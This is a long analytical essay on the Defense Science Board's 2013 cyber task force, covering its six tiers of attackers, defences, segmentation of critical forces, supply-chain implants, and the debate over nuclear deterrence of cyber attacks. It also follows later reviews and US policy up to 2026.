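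Users elsewhere were no more careful. In April 2011, the chief information officer of a technology organisation sent about 2,000 employees a fake e-mail that seemed to come from the chief financial officer. It warned of a mistake in their tax records and asked them to follow a link, and almost half did.

The experience of the department's contractors better shows what good upkeep can achieve. After attackers broke into several of them in 2005, Deputy Defense Secretary Gordon England met the heads of the largest contractors and set up a scheme for sharing information about attacks. The companies then divided their networks into segments, monitored them around the clock and audited each one regularly. Managers whose segment failed an audit had to explain to the chief executive and the board how they would fix it.

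The task force reported that these companies still could not block every attack from the middle and high tiers, and did not stop every low-tier attack either. But they had made attacks more expensive and freed their staff to hunt for intruders. The report gives no figures for these gains, and task force co-chair Lewis Von Thaer worked for one of the largest defence contractors. Even so, the example suggests that maintenance makes a real difference and that some skilled attackers still get through.

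Evidence from the red teams and contractors does not test defence against Tiers V and VI. Most war games and red teams at the time used only low- and mid-tier methods, and the task force described a recent National Security Agency exercise as one of the first attempts to go further. Its case against trying to defend fully against the top tiers therefore has to rest on the difficulty of finding planted flaws, which it illustrated with Project GUNMAN and a hypothetical chip.

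### A different aim for each pair of tiers

The task force matched its defences to the three pairs of tiers:

| Attackers | Aim | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers I and II | Keep them out | Patching, audits, training and isolation of old equipment |
| Tiers III and IV | Limit the damage | Monitoring inside networks, disconnection of infected parts and backup channels |
| Tiers V and VI | Deter them and raise their costs | Segmented forces, better intelligence and the ability to retaliate |

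For Tiers I and II, the task force mostly wanted the department to apply ordinary security measures consistently. The department's networks connected about six million devices, which different organisations ran in different ways. The task force proposed common minimum standards, which it compared to building codes. A building code requires sound wiring in every house but lets the houses differ in other ways.

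Under this plan, auditors would check each network segment every 12 to 18 months. Staff would treat any equipment too old to patch as already compromised and put it behind firewalls. The task force criticised the department for granting exemptions to new systems too readily. It wanted people who broke the rules to lose network access until they had retrained, and thought repeated failures should be grounds for dismissal.

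The report took the State Department as a model. The department scanned its network of 100,000 desktop computers every 36 to 72 hours, graded each part and published the grades internally, so that managers with poor results came under pressure from their peers.

Stopping simple attacks also helps against stronger opponents, because a security team dealing with hundreds of routine infections has little time to hunt for skilled intruders. The Defense Science Board described the goal as reducing the "noise level" on the networks.

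To defend against Tiers III and IV, the department would have to detect intruders inside its networks and keep working despite them. Many of its sensors monitored the points where its networks met the internet. The task force also wanted sensors behind the firewalls, and even inside weapons. For example, a sensor in a weapon's navigation unit could raise an alarm if the processor began doing calculations unrelated to navigation. An attacker would then have to defeat both the unit and its sensor.

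Removing an intruder is difficult as well. The task force warned that sophisticated intruders often watch defenders try to remove them and may return within minutes or hours. It recommended a separate, or *out-of-band*, command channel for the most sensitive systems, and alternative ways to communicate for less critical ones. Defenders can then coordinate without relying on a network the intruders may be watching. The separate channel can be slower, because the most critical functions usually don't need a fast link.

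Good maintenance could make each operation by Tier V and VI attackers more expensive, though it would not keep them out. For example, a state with $1 billion could afford 20 operations at $50 million each, but only ten if better defences doubled the price. That would weaken an opponent whose strength lies partly in running many operations at once, but the systems it still attacked would remain vulnerable.

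The report's table of commercial security products listed nine kinds and rated none for Tiers V or VI. It rated three for Tiers I and II, one for Tiers I to III and five for Tiers I to IV.

The ratings for the middle tiers look generous. One product rated for Tiers I to IV controls and tracks who may read a document, but its only listed benefit is that it "mitigates some information disclosures". The task force cited no test results for any of the ratings, so it is safer to read "addressed" as "made somewhat harder".

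The report acknowledged that the products did not deal with Tiers V and VI directly, but said they should make it harder for such attackers to move data without being noticed. That would help against a spy copying designs, but would do little against an altered chip that shuts down an aircraft, because the chip has no data to move.

### Returning to a trusted state

If an attack succeeds, the defender will want to return the system to a known safe state. The usual method is to reinstall the software from a master copy, which the task force called a "gold copy". But the master copy may also contain the attacker's code.

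Suppose an attacker hides an implant in version 3 of the navigation software. The contractor does not notice, approves version 3 and stores it as the master copy. Versions 4 and 5 build on it, so they contain the implant too. In a war, the attacker triggers the implant and the units fail. Technicians wipe them and install the master copy of version 5, which puts the implant back.

The contractor could return to version 2 if it still had a copy and knew when the implant arrived. But version 2 lacks every later repair, so a teenager with an attack kit might be able to break into it. The longer the implant stays hidden, the more repairs the contractor must give up to remove it.

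The Defense Science Board recommended checking each update to make sure only the intended changes entered the master copy. The department already used tools for this on some important systems, such as those that control the firing of strategic weapons. The tools required so much human work that using them everywhere would be difficult, and the task force hoped industry would automate more of that work.

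Checking the changes also works only if the first copy was clean, and it does nothing about hardware. Reinstalling the navigation software does not remove the altered chip. The task force accepted that its measures might not be enough against hardware flaws. Until the department could reliably return systems to a trusted state, the task force wanted the most important forces kept separate from the others throughout their working lives.

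### Twenty aircraft out of hundreds

The task force called this separation *segmentation*. For example, it suggested choosing 20 aircraft by tail number from a fleet of hundreds. They would belong to the protected-conventional capability, a small force meant to be able to strike back after a Tier V–VI attack. The air force would keep these 20 off the networks the other aircraft use and give them no other missions.

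The ban on other missions was a response to the air force's use of the same B-52s for both nuclear and conventional missions. More people had access to the bombers on conventional missions, and each additional person is another possible route for an attacker.

According to the Defense Science Board, the segmented aircraft would probably be slightly less capable than the others in normal conditions, because they could not use all the networks that give US forces their advantage. Under a serious cyber attack, they would be far more capable than the others. The task force did not calculate how many segmented aircraft the department needed, but it wanted enough to be credible and not so many that they became a "resource black hole".

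Separation would prevent a technician from infecting the 20 aircraft with a laptop used on the rest of the fleet, and an intruder from reaching them through the general network. But it would not remove a flaw already inside them. The 20 aircraft come off the same production line as the others and may contain the same altered chip. If a certain speed or location triggers the chip, it does not need a network connection.

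The Department of Defense would have to replace suspect parts with ones from sources it trusts. It had run a Trusted Foundry Program since 2004 to help protect the parts in its critical systems. But trusted chip factories are expensive to build, and the department needs many different chips, some of them generations old.

The task force warned that completely isolating the chosen systems, rebuilding them with trusted parts and adding other ways to navigate could quickly cost billions of dollars. It preferred cheaper compromises, such as reserving some bombers for critical missions and relying more on submarines, which already operate in isolation. These compromises would make it harder for an enemy to reach the forces while they are in service, but would offer much less protection against flaws planted during manufacturing, the method that defines Tier V.

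### Intelligence about the attackers

The task force concluded that the department could not adequately reduce the threat from Tiers V and VI without better intelligence. If inspectors cannot search everything, they need to know where to look. The United States found the GUNMAN typewriters only after a tip-off from a friendly government.

The report recommended that US agencies identify the foreign organisations that develop cyber weapons, along with their leaders, tools, intentions and supply-chain partners. It also recommended assessing, within 18 months, how selected companies make electronic parts. The Defense Intelligence Agency had begun giving managers of major weapon programmes information about threats from suppliers, but the Defense Science Board considered this effort too narrow and immature for the most critical systems.

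If the navigation contractor learned from such a warning that a foreign intelligence service had contacts at its chip supplier, the contractor could stop using that supplier or closely examine a few hundred chips. Without the warning, it would have to examine every part from every supplier.

Officials also often classified the details when an attacker compromised one of the department's systems, so people who ran similar systems did not hear about it. The task force therefore proposed counting both the intelligence reports that agencies produced and the ones that led somebody to change a system. This is sensible because a report protects nothing unless somebody acts on it. But it does not measure how many operations the agencies missed, so if the contractor never receives a warning, its chips may be clean or the attackers may have hidden their tampering.

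### The price

The task force did not prepare detailed cost estimates. It sorted its recommendations into rough annual bands:

| Recommendation | Cost per year | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the nuclear forces, and set up the mix of cyber, protected-conventional and nuclear forces | Over $500 million | 36–60 months |
| Improve intelligence on adversaries | Under $50 million | 12–24 months |
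| Build offensive cyber forces | $50–100 million | 12–24 months |
| Improve defences against the low and middle tiers | Under $50 million | 6–18 months |
| Change the department's attitude to security | Under $50 million | 12–48 months |
| Build resilience into the armed forces | $50–100 million | 12–24 months |

The recommendations below the top row would together cost at most $350 million a year. The cost estimate for the top row has no upper limit, and even at $500 million a year, that row would total $1.5 billion to $2.5 billion over the stated three to five years.

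Some of the low figures are hard to believe. $50 million a year is only about $8 for each of the six million devices. The task force expected automation to save enough staff time to keep total spending on defence about the same, and it thought the agencies could improve intelligence by moving resources from counterterrorism. Both are possible, but the task force showed no calculations for either.

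The report also did not estimate the cost of protecting every military system against Tiers V and VI, although the claim that this is unaffordable is central to its argument. The claim is plausible, since protecting even a small force falls in the most expensive band. But the cost might not rise in proportion to the number of systems, because many of them could share a trusted chip design or a better inspection tool.

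### Can the department assure what it cannot certify?

The task force considered it infeasible to certify a system against Tiers III and IV, yet it wanted certain forces to have "assured operation" against Tiers V and VI. It is hard to see how testers could certify a bomber against China if they cannot certify a system against a skilled criminal gang.

The two positions are compatible if "assured" means that enough of the force will work, even if some of it has flaws. Testers can check some of what this requires, such as backup communications.

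To measure the protected force, the Defense Science Board proposed that analysts use tests, studies and war games to estimate whether each system could stay in contact with its commanders, survive until launch and deliver its weapon. They would then show the average across all the systems on a dial with red, yellow and green zones.

The average could be badly misleading, though. Suppose an attack gives each of the 20 aircraft a 50% chance of failing, and the air force needs at least five of them. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least five work is over 99%. Now suppose all 20 use the same chip, and there is a 50% chance that an enemy has altered it. Either every aircraft works or none does, so the chance that at least five work is only 50%. Expected availability is 50% in both cases, so the dial would look the same.

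The testers could tell the two cases apart only if they knew whether the aircraft share a hidden flaw, and the task force said that testers could not reliably find such flaws. The department can reduce the danger by using different kinds of weapon, as the task force suggested, but a bomber and a submarine may still contain parts from the same factory. The task force proposed reasonable ways to improve the department's chances against Tiers V and VI, but no way to show that the department had achieved assured operation.

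The task force wanted every system to withstand attackers in Tiers I and II. This requirement is easier to check because these attackers use publicly known flaws, which testers can try themselves.

### What later reviews found

The Board returned to the subject three years later, again with Von Thaer as a co-chair. Its *Cyber Defense Management* (2016) found encouraging signs, including greater awareness and effective red teams, but concluded that most of the department's systems were "still not adequately protected."

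The 2016 task force dealt mainly with upkeep. It found that the department still collected most of its compliance data by hand, and it saw no sign that any part of the department was consistently measuring how its defences performed against real attacks. It also recommended that commanders include cyber security in their reports on their units' readiness, much as the 2013 task force had.

The report cited work by the State Department and Australia's signals intelligence agency as evidence that good maintenance deflects the vast majority of attacks. This supports the view that the red teams' success in 2012 was largely a result of neglect. However, the report specified that it meant the majority by number. A defence that stops 999 simple attacks but misses one altered chip has a success rate of 99.9%, yet may still lose the aircraft the chip was installed in. The report did not cover supply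 chain security, so it offered little new on Tier V.

In 2018, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reviewed the security of the Defense Department's weapon systems and concluded that the department was just beginning to grapple with the scale of their vulnerabilities. HSToday's *Defense Dept. Just Beginning to Grapple with Scale of Weapon-Systems Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities* reported that the department planned to spend about $1.66 trillion on developing its major weapon systems.

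The best continuing record comes from the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which tells Congress and the Secretary of Defense whether weapons work in realistic conditions. According to Defense Daily's *DOT&E Report*, the office's findings for 2017 were that some network defences had improved but problems with patching persisted. MeriTalk described another of the office's reports, which found that red teams sometimes had more difficulty breaking in, but that foreign attackers were improving at least as fast.

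DOT&E also wrote in its report for the 2022 fiscal year that shortages of people and resources limited its ability to test the department against red teams posing as hostile states. So ten years after the task force finished its work, there was still little evidence on the strongest attackers, those in Tiers V and VI.

The same report recommended *zero trust*, an approach to security that assumes attackers are already inside the network. DOT&E said that years of its assessments had confirmed this assumption, and that even a partial version of the approach could help well-trained defenders keep critical missions going. The 2013 task force gave similar advice for Tiers III and IV.

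The following year, DOT&E reported that relatively simple cyber attacks delivered by radio had caused critical disruptions to missions. The air force can segment 20 bombers by disconnecting them from its general network, but they will still need radios and radar, which an attacker may be able to use to get in.

DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) found that six of the 12 systems it assessed could survive in combat, four could not and two partly could. The shortfalls were mainly due to cyber vulnerabilities. These results appear better than those of the previous nine years, when only 40 of 132 systems (30%) passed.

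The results could reflect real progress or luck, because twelve systems are too few to establish a trend. If the true rate were still 30%, about one in eight groups of 12 systems would include at least six survivable ones. The ratings also cover physical threats such as missiles, and the office does not assess the same systems each year.

The task force recommended separation for the most critical missions, but the department has been making more use of cloud computing, in which many users share the same remote computers. DOT&E warned that this has concentrated the risks to several missions on shared infrastructure. Commanders have good reasons to share, because it makes data more useful and is often cheaper, but one successful attack could then disrupt several missions at once.

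Testers have begun to look more closely at the supply chain. DOT&E based its judgement of the cyber security of a new radar-jamming system carried by navy aircraft partly on an analysis of the suppliers. It also recommended assessing the facilities that produce the department's software. It kept its findings on the jammer classified, so outsiders cannot tell whether the analysis found anything.

Current rules require cyber testing during the development of all the department's systems, including early prototypes, according to *Operational Resilience in Cyberspace*, from the Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering. In practice, coverage is uneven. DOT&E did not have enough data to judge whether the collection of systems US Cyber Command uses for its own operations could keep working under a cyber attack.

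Fewer people are also available to do this work. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) says the GAO reported in June 2026 that staff cuts since May 2025 had limited the depth and breadth of DOT&E's oversight. The remaining officers told the GAO that they were responsible for more weapons, often outside their own fields. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* adds that the GAO saw a greater chance of weapons reaching the troops with "undocumented shortfalls", including in their ability to survive an attack. The GAO did not identify any case where this had already happened.

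## How was deterrence meant to cover what defence could not?

Deterrence means persuading an opponent that it would lose more than it gained by attacking. The task force concluded that the Department of Defense had to rely on deterrence against Tiers V and VI, because no defence would reliably keep those attackers out. But a threat to retaliate depends on the forces behind it, and the Defense Science Board said that a well-planned first strike combining cyber and other means could leave the United States unable to use any of its offensive forces in reply.

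### What is an existential cyber attack?

The task force most wanted to deter an *existential cyber attack*, one that could make the government lose control of the country. The country could lose large parts of its armed forces and of the systems that provide power, communications, fuel, transport, emergency services and banking.

The task force imagined a population without electricity, money or telephones, and without fuel because petrol pumps run on electricity. Food and medicine would soon stop reaching people, and the police and hospitals would barely function. If the effects were reversible, the harm might be no worse than a power cut of a few days. If the attack wrecked generators, pumps and engines, rebuilding could take months or years, because the country would lack the spare parts and the factories to make them.

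The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or days without power. Officials would have to judge during a crisis whether the government might lose control, and a nuclear response could depend on that judgment.

### The escalation ladder

A government that can respond only with nuclear weapons may decide not to respond at all, and its opponents may count on that. The task force therefore proposed an *escalation ladder*, a set of responses ordered from mild to extreme. Offensive cyber operations and a protected conventional force would form the lower rungs, with nuclear weapons at the top.

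Offensive cyber operations would let the president answer an attack in kind. The Defense Science Board called this capability critical but "fragile". Gaining access to a military target can take months or years, and the opponent can end that access by upgrading the system or finding the implant. A badly designed cyber weapon may also spread back to its owner's systems, or the enemy may reuse it.

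Cyber weapons are also hard to threaten with, because revealing one can make it unusable. A bomber can patrol in full view and still be used the next day. If the United States had hidden an implant in an opponent's air defence radars, it could prove this by switching off one radar for an hour, but the opponent would then search all the others.

The task force wanted US Cyber Command to be able to run potentially hundreds of operations at once and to model how a war on that scale might unfold. It compared what was known about cyber war to what was known about nuclear weapons just after 1945. Strategists then needed decades to work out how nuclear weapons could keep the peace with the Soviet Union.

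The protected-conventional force would strike with non-nuclear weapons that an opponent could plainly see. It would consist mainly of long-range bombers and submarines armed with cruise missiles, segmented from the rest of the armed forces. Four such submarines at sea could carry more than 600 missiles. The task force wanted this force to provide a step between conventional and nuclear war, so that a president whose other forces had failed would still have a non-nuclear option.

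The task force also listed conventional ballistic missiles, though none were in service. These fit badly with its requirement for unambiguous signals, because an opponent's radar cannot show whether an approaching missile carries a nuclear warhead.

The task force's first recommendation was that US Strategic Command ensure that nuclear forces would remain available during a full-spectrum Tier V–VI attack, including one carried out through suppliers or insiders. The recommendation covered the bombers, missiles and submarines, and the command and communications systems that connect them to the president. Planners had traditionally called these forces "survivable" if they could withstand a nuclear strike. The task force extended the term to cyber attacks and noted that nobody had assessed most of the systems from end to end against such an attack. A 2007 Air Force study had dealt with part of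 the problem for land-based missiles.

The task force did not specify which attacks would call for which responses, and it left the mix of forces and the "red lines" for further study.

### Do only a few states with much to lose reach the top tiers?

The task force wrote that deterrence would remain viable "only because" the attackers in Tiers V and VI were a few states with much to lose, and because the United States could be confident of identifying whoever carried out an existential attack.

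China and Russia, the two potential adversaries named in the Defense Science Board's report, have a lot to lose. But the number of attackers is less certain, now that criminals such as TeamPCP have created vulnerabilities and AI has made unknown flaws easier to find. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists has described the small number of states able to use cyber weapons strategically as a "temporary illusion of an exclusive cyber club".

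Planting malicious code in hundreds of programs falls far short of making a government lose control of a country. Deterrence can still work as Tier V methods spread if only a few states can carry out an existential attack, and the task force's premise would have been stronger if it had said so.

The 2013 task force accepted that threats would not deter terrorists and lone attackers, and relied on defence to stop them. That works only while these attackers remain in the lower tiers, and they may not stay there. The Defense Science Board's *Task Force on Cyber Deterrence* (2017) warned that virtually anyone with substantial resources could develop or buy the means to attack parts of US infrastructure.

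The task force's own remark about proxies also complicates deterrence. Suppose a state plants flaws in the American power grid and gives a criminal gang the means to use them. The gang has no cities or army to threaten, but the state does, so the United States can still deter the state if it can prove the connection. But if the gang disobeys its sponsor and causes a far larger blackout than the sponsor wanted, deterrence has failed, because the people who made the decision had little to lose. The threat of retaliation might still make states more careful about whom they give such tools to.

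### Could the United States identify the attacker?

The task force conceded that *attribution*, or working out who was responsible, can be slow and difficult for an isolated attack. It believed a truly damaging attack would be easier to trace, because it would need a lot of planning and several routes into the target, which usually leave clues. Intelligence agencies would have time to investigate an attack that built up over a long period, while the size of a sudden attack would provide clues and perhaps a warning.

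An attacker who breaks into many companies can be easier to identify. Suppose each break-in has a 10% chance of leaving a clue that identifies the attacker. If the attacker breaks into 20 companies, and the chances are independent, the probability of leaving at least one such clue is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. But a careful attacker may avoid the same mistakes everywhere, in which case the chances are not independent. The attacker can also plant false clues to make someone else appear responsible. In its 2017 study, the Board warned of these "false flag" operations and said that examining the hacked systems would often not be enough to identify the most capable attackers.

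Events since 2013 support the task force's claims about attribution better than its claims about warning. US officials traced both the SolarWinds operation and Volt Typhoon to foreign states, but only after the intruders had spent months or years inside their victims' networks. Nobody has publicly established who was behind the XZ Utils back door. None of these cases was an existential attack, so they are only indirect evidence.

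The political situation would also help investigators identify the attacker. In *A Cyber-Survivable Military* (The National Interest, 2013), Vincent Manzo of the Center for Strategic and International Studies argued that a state would try to disable US forces only during a full-scale military confrontation or on the brink of one. The list of suspects would then be short. But a third country could take advantage of the crisis, and a president considering nuclear retaliation would need stronger evidence than what makes a country a likely suspect.

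Deterrence also depends on what the attacker expects. The Arms Control Association's *Study Sees Cyber Risk for U.S. Arsenal* quotes March 2013 testimony by General Keith Alexander, then head of Cyber Command. He was confident that foreign leaders believed the United States would trace a major attack back to them, but he did not rule out that a future government might misjudge this. A leader who wrongly expects to remain anonymous may attack even if American investigators would quickly identify them.

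### Catastrophe and everyday espionage

The task force wrote that adversaries had infiltrated US systems for years and that the United States had "almost never deterred" them. It could still hope to deter an existential attack, because a state that destroyed the power grid would risk war with the United States, whereas a spy who copied the navigation contractor's designs probably would not. Alexander made the same distinction when he told the Senate that he had some confidence in deterring major attacks between states but that the country was not deterring low-level harassment.

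Press coverage often missed this. Gizmodo's *Pentagon* presented the nuclear advice in its headline as a call to threaten hackers with a nuclear strike, and suggested that it applied "if China ever hacks us". China was already hacking the United States, and the task force did not propose nuclear retaliation for it.

An intruder who is spying can be hard to tell from one preparing an attack. The task force acknowledged that access gained for intelligence can help a later military operation. If investigators find foreign code in a power station's control system, they may not know whether the intruder wants to learn how the station works or to shut it down. Volt Typhoon worried US officials because its targets suggested sabotage rather than spying.

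### The dispute over nuclear retaliation

In a June 2013 Washington Post article, reproduced by Almendron, Richard Clarke and Steven Andreasen urged President Obama to rule out a nuclear response to cyber attacks. Clarke had advised George W. Bush on cyber security, and Andreasen had worked on arms control at Bill Clinton's National Security Council. Elbridge Colby, then an analyst at the research organisation CNA, defended the task force in *Cyberwar and the Nuclear Option*, published in The National Interest.

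The 2010 Nuclear Posture Review, the government's statement of nuclear policy, limited the use of nuclear weapons to "extreme circumstances". It did not mention cyber attacks, but the task force thought a catastrophic one would presumably qualify. Clarke and Andreasen saw this as exploiting the fine print of a policy meant to reduce the role of nuclear weapons. The review's stated objective was to make deterring nuclear attack the "sole purpose" of these weapons, but it had not yet adopted that rule. The task force's reading was therefore possible, even if it went against the review's aims.

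The task force wrote that the existential impact of a nuclear and a cyber attack would be the same. Clarke and Andreasen replied that this diminished the unique danger of nuclear war. Farnsworth, in *Is There A Place For Nuclear Deterrence in Cyberspace?*, pointed out that fewer than 100 nuclear weapons could immediately kill tens of millions of Americans, while even a blackout of the whole East Coast would kill far fewer. He therefore thought a nuclear response to a cyber attack would be disproportionate, and that opponents would not believe the threat.

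Colby agreed that nuclear retaliation for a disabled oil refinery or fighter wing would be absurd. He defended it only for cyber attacks on a scale comparable to a nuclear strike. This answers the objection that nuclear retaliation would be disproportionate, but it also limits the threat of retaliation to a kind of attack nobody had ever carried out.

**Would conventional weapons be enough?** Barry Blechman of the Stimson Center told the Arms Control Association that he saw no reason to doubt that conventional or cyber retaliation would deter cyber attacks. The 2010 review had threatened a "devastating conventional military response" to chemical and biological attacks, which can also kill many people. Colby doubted that conventional weapons could do enough damage to outweigh what an attacker would gain by crippling the United States. He added that the attack might also have disabled US conventional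 forces.

Russ Wellen asked in Foreign Policy In Focus why nuclear command systems would be any safer. General Robert Kehler, then head of Strategic Command, had told the Senate that many of these systems used dedicated wires outside the larger network. He knew of no significant vulnerability that would cut the president off from the nuclear forces, but he was "very concerned" about a possible attack and wanted a comprehensive review.

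Colby's second argument is also weaker if the department follows the task force's advice. A working protected conventional force would give the president a non-nuclear response after the general forces fail. If the methods for protecting that force do not work, it is less clear that similar methods would protect the nuclear forces.

**Would the threat cause haste?** Clarke and Andreasen argued that the policy would require the United States to be ready to use nuclear weapons "very early" and to keep them ready for prompt launch. They cited the Board's observation that cyber attacks can happen very quickly, but the task force was discussing who should have authority over offensive cyber operations, and its report does not call for early nuclear use. Colby replied, more convincingly, that the policy would not oblige a president to use nuclear weapons, and that leaders with well-protected forces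 would have more time to examine the evidence.

Clarke and Andreasen expected Russia and China to copy a US policy of keeping open a nuclear response to cyber attacks, which would make further reductions in nuclear weapons harder. Farnsworth feared that the policy would also give other countries a new reason to acquire them. Colby thought that ruling out a nuclear response was more dangerous. If the United States did so, China might, for instance, threaten a massive cyber attack to make it back down in a confrontation over disputed islands.

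Neither side could test its prediction. In 2020, Russia published its conditions for using nuclear weapons. One is action against government or military sites whose loss would disrupt its nuclear response. That condition could cover a cyber attack, but it does not show that Russia was copying the United States.

James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Arms Control Association that cyber weapons could do only limited damage and that cyber deterrence did not work. US intelligence agencies saw only a "remote chance" of a major attack on infrastructure within two years, and thought Russia and China were unlikely to launch one outside a conflict or crisis.

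*Cyberwar, cyberespionage and media manipulation*, a blog post republished by GlobalSecurity.org, treated the report as part of a campaign to raise spending on cyber security, from which some of the Board's members could profit. The members' interests are a good reason to check the task force's claims, but they do not make those claims false. The post also wrongly states that the report puts Stuxnet in Tier IV.

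Manzo questioned more specifically whether an attacker could disable the US armed forces at the start of a war. The attacker would have to study many secure systems, plant code in them and keep it working for months or years until a war began, while the defenders might find the code or replace the system. The same problem makes American cyber weapons fragile, so the task force had reason to take it seriously. Manzo accepted that a protected force might still be a prudent precaution, though it would leave fewer weapons for more common conflicts.

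The recommendation to protect the nuclear forces holds despite these objections. The task force stated that the forces must survive a cyber attack whether or not anyone believes the United States would answer such an attack with nuclear weapons. If Russia could disable American nuclear command systems with planted flaws, the United States could no longer reliably deter a Russian *nuclear* attack. Manzo agreed, and warned that the controversy over retaliation should not overshadow the need to protect the forces. Clarke and Andreasen argued against extending the nuclear threat to cyber attacks, so someone could fully accept their argument and still support the task force's first recommendation.

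### What the Board changed in 2017

James Gosler, who co-chaired the 2013 study, also led the Defense Science Board's 2017 study with James Miller, a former head of policy at the Defense Department. The Board again concluded that the country could not fully defend itself against Russia and China and needed a small, protected force able to retaliate. This force, which the Board called the "thin line", included cyber, nuclear and non-nuclear weapons. If the non-nuclear part failed, the president might face "an unnecessarily early decision of nuclear use".

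The new study distinguished deterrence by *denial*, which reduces what an attacker can hope to gain, from deterrence by *cost imposition*, which threatens punishment. It varied the balance between them by opponent:

| Opponent | Main approach |
|---|---|
| Russia and China | Threaten retaliation, because defence cannot prevent a catastrophic attack |
| Iran and North Korea | Deny them the ability to carry out a catastrophic attack, and threaten retaliation as well |
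| Terrorist groups | Prevent attacks and defend against them, because threats may not work |

Tailoring deterrence to each country's leaders is more useful than having one policy for everyone in Tiers V and VI, since different leaders value different things. The Board wanted planners to study the individuals who would decide whether to attack, some of whom might care more about their own money than about their country's economy.

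The Board also dealt more fully with lesser attacks, warning that many small ones could together amount to "death by 1,000 hacks". By then it had real cases to consider, including Iran's disruption of American banks in 2012 and 2013, North Korea's attack on Sony Pictures in 2014 and Russia's interference in the 2016 election. The United States had answered some of them with sanctions and diplomatic measures, but the Board thought it "far from clear" that these responses would deter anyone in future.

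The Board said that threatening massive retaliation for limited attacks by nuclear powers was "not credible". It recommended a "playbook" of proportionate responses, including prosecutions, sanctions and cyber operations. It also saw an advantage in the secrecy of cyber operations, which the 2013 task force had treated as a problem for signalling. A covert operation can punish foreign leaders without humiliating them in public, which makes it easier for them not to strike back.

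The Board noted that the United States regards ordinary cyber espionage as legitimate and does a great deal of it, so being caught should have consequences but need not bring retaliation. It put the theft of commercial secrets and the hacking of political parties in a separate category, "costly cyber intrusions", which the government should try to deter. It left open what to do about malicious code found in the electrical grid. If such implants were acceptable, the United States might want to place some in other countries' grids; if not, it should punish whoever planted them.

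The Board had grown more worried about the dangers of deterrence. Each side might see an advantage in disabling the other's forces first, and a country that detected such an attack might use its weapons before it lost them. The Board considered arms control unworkable because nobody could verify compliance, but it hoped that agreed rules of behaviour would reduce the risk.

Some in government were less confident than the Board. The study cites James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, who told the Senate in January 2017 that he could not put much stock in cyber deterrence because cyber capabilities, unlike nuclear weapons, are hard to see and do not last. The Board took this as a reason to have credible non-cyber responses as well.

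The report also asked Strategic Command to assess every year whether the nuclear forces could withstand a top-level cyber attack. In December 2017, Congress made an annual assessment of nuclear command and control a legal requirement.

### US policy since 2018

The first Trump administration came closer to an explicit nuclear threat. According to Defense News (2018), a leaked draft of its Nuclear Posture Review said the president would have more options to deter Russian attacks, including cyberattacks on nuclear command systems. The Defense Department removed that line before publication.

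The published version still broadened the policy. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) compared it with the 2010 review and found two new sentences, under which extreme circumstances "could include significant non-nuclear strategic attacks", among them attacks on civilians, infrastructure, nuclear forces and nuclear command systems. The passage does not mention cyber attacks, but officials told the Los Angeles Times that it was partly meant to deter large-scale cyber warfare (*Trump strategy review calls for building smaller nuclear weapons*, 2018).

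This threshold appears lower than the task force's. An attack on infrastructure can be "significant" without threatening the government's control of the country, and an attack on nuclear command systems might not harm any civilians. Colby had suggested in 2013 that attacks on these systems could also qualify.

Officials disagreed with outsiders about how much had changed. General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the idea was already in the 2010 review, but "we just didn't say what we meant", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Posture Review Calls for Changes to Nuclear Arsenal*. *US May Consider Nuclear Response to 'Extreme' Non-Nuclear Attack* (2018) reports that Deputy Defense Secretary Patrick Shanahan called the clarification "stabilizing", but the department's policy chief, John Rood, would not speculate about when a non-nuclear attack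 might bring a nuclear response. Critics quoted in CyberScoop's *Experts push back on Trump administration’s call to respond to cyberattacks* said the policy was far too ambiguous. Some ambiguity helps deterrence, because an attacker cannot plan to stay just below an unknown limit, but it also makes the limit easier to cross by mistake.

The Biden administration's 2022 review kept the option open in narrower terms, concluding that nuclear weapons were needed to deter nuclear attack and "a narrow range" of other strategic attacks with very serious consequences. It did not adopt the "sole purpose" policy that Clarke and Andreasen had wanted.

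US cyber policy later moved away from waiting to retaliate. In its 2018 cyber strategy, the Defense Department said it would "defend forward" by disrupting hostile activity at its source, including activity below the level of armed conflict. In its 2023 strategy, it concluded from experience that cyber capabilities held in reserve or used in isolation have little deterrent effect on their own. This fits the 2013 task force's doubts about relying on cyber weapons alone.

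In 2026, the second Trump administration was revising both its cyber and nuclear policies. In *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in September that officials had previewed a cyber strategy that emphasised offensive operations and AI. On nuclear policy, the Arms Control Association published *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) in August and *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026) in September.

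Colby, now the under secretary of defense for policy, said the department was working to increase the nuclear options available to the president, according to Raw Story's *Panic as Pentagon quietly moves to expand Trump's 'nuclear options'* (2026). In 2013, he argued that a nuclear response to a cyber attack need not involve many weapons. Smaller options could make the threat of such a response more believable, whether or not that is their purpose, but his critics could reply that they would also make a president more likely to carry it out.

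The conventional deterrent may be weaker than the task force hoped. Tucker (2026) wrote in *Pentagon update on National Defense Strategy cites progress, omits key threats* that the department's September update to Congress masked depleted arsenals. If the shortage extends to long-range cruise missiles, the protected bombers and submarines might survive a cyber attack with too few weapons to fire.

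## Which later frameworks cite the tiers, and what did they keep?

In 2018, researchers at MITRE described all six tiers in a survey for the Department of Homeland Security and rated them alongside other ways of classifying attackers. The Defense Science Board cited the 2013 report in two later studies, once as its most recent work on cyber security and once for the definition of "cyber". Other published rankings resemble the tiers but don't cite the report.

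A later framework with a similar ranking may not have borrowed it from the Board. The Board had already separated accidental bugs from planted flaws in a 2007 study, so a later writer could have taken that idea from there or worked it out independently. A citation is better evidence of influence, but authors often cite a long report for a single fact, which may not concern the tiers.

### The survey for Homeland Security

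*Cyber Threat Modeling* (Bodeau, McCollum and Fox, 2018) compared threat models, which are structured descriptions of possible attackers and what they might do. The comparison was for a Homeland Security programme that aimed to improve the defences of banks and other financial firms. The programme needed a model for measuring risk, staging practice attacks and choosing which new security products to look for.

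MITRE runs a federally funded research centre for the department, but the survey carries a notice that its results do not necessarily reflect official opinion. It therefore records three specialists' views of the tiers and is not evidence that the department adopted them.

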